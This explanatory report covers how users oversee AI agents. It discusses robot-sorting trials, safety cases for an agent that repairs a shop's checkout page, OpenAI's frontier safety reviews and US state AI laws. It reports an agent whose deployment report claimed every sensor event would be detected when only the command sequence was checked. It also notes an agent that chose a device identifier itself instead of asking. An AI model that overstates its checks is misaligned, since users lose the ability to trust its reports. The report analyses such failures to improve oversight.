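An agent that stops to ask can avoid errors that no later check would catch, such as doing the wrong job well, but it has to notice that something is missing. The robot agent in the sorting trials lacked the official identifier of its device. It picked one itself instead of asking, and the mismatch lasted until a later handover corrected it. Questions also delay the job when nobody is there to answer. If an agent asks one at six in the evening and its user returns at nine the next morning, the job loses 15 hours. Users can reduce these delays by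 settling predictable questions in advance, though this makes the instructions longer.

### When an agent's report claims too much

Each of these safeguards is weaker if the user relies on the agent's own account of what it has checked. Liu and colleagues found an example in the second sorting trial, in which the program had to photograph each item before the robot could pick it up.

When an item reached the camera, the program signaled the conveyor to stop and then analyzed the pictures. It couldn't read the sensors that detect passing items during the analysis. The agents' deployment report concluded that the program would still detect every sensor event because it signaled the conveyor to stop first.

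The code confirmed only the sequence of the commands. A conveyor takes time to stop, and a sensor can change state in that time. If the belt moved at 10 centimeters a second and slowed evenly to a halt over half a second (both numbers are invented), it would travel another 2.5 centimeters after the stop command. To show that the program missed nothing, someone would have had to measure the stopping time and work out what could pass a sensor before the program read it again.

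This is one documented case on a laboratory workstation, so it can't show how often agents overstate their checks. But a user could easily accept the mistake, because the report described a real check and the program did sort the items. In the cost model, the user would believe that the checking, at cost *V*, had lowered *p* more than it really had. A better report would list each claim with the check behind it and mark the stopping time as unmeasured.

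The agents also had trouble finding the cause of a fault. When messages from the sensors arrived garbled, the agent in charge suspected the communication settings. It did not discover that its program was reading only five bytes of each six-byte reply until it received an outside request to look at the raw data.

The trials suggest a useful way to limit what has to be trusted. The language models wrote the control program, but ordinary code with fixed rules then ran the conveyor and the arm. Liu and colleagues could draw that code as a small set of states and transitions between them, which a model checker can search. The search would be useful only if the model of the code included the time the conveyor takes to stop.

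### A safety case for one use

Someone still has to decide whether the safeguards together are enough. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers justify that decision with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as an organized argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The argument divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence that a critic can examine.

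The online shop could write one for an agent that repairs its checkout page, where an unnoticed error would cost up to $2,000.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach card details or backups | A search of everything its permissions allow | A new permission |
| Staff can restore the page quickly enough to limit a loss to $2,000 | Regular practice at restoring it | An error that stays hidden for days |
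| Fewer than one repair in 100 contains an unnoticed error | 300 closely inspected trials without one | A new version of the model |

If all three claims are true, the expected harm is at most $20 per job, which the shop can compare with its savings. The conclusion depends on every claim, and if the shop is 95% sure of each and they are independent, it can be only about 86% sure of all three. The case covers only repairs to this page, so the shop needs a new case if it lets the same agent pay refunds.

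Researchers have proposed safety cases for the most advanced AI models since at least 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could use: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, the AI is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The shop's first two claims are about control, and the third is closer to trustworthiness. As models become more capable, developers can no longer argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, and have to rely on the other kinds of argument.

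OpenAI began to adopt the idea in autumn 2026. On 28 September, during its pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before OpenAI continues any reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. The paper describes full safety cases as a long-term goal and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is difficult to predict.

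In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company uses such evidence from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

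These reviews give OpenAI a reason to collect evidence before a model causes trouble. But OpenAI writes the argument, judges it, and stands to gain from a release. Outside testers examine its most capable models before release, which helps, although testing a model's general behavior can't cover every system that customers will connect it to.

### What the state laws require

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments could use safety cases to judge whether developers comply with future rules. Three American states have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about safety.

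California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) adds that SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days.

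New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties from about the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

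Meeting these duties does not certify an agent for a particular job. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, covers catastrophic risks from its models, not failures such as a broken checkout page. The laws also regulate the company that develops the model, but much of the danger can come from how a customer connects it to other systems. For example, an audit of Anthropic would not have examined PocketOS's access token or its storage company's system.
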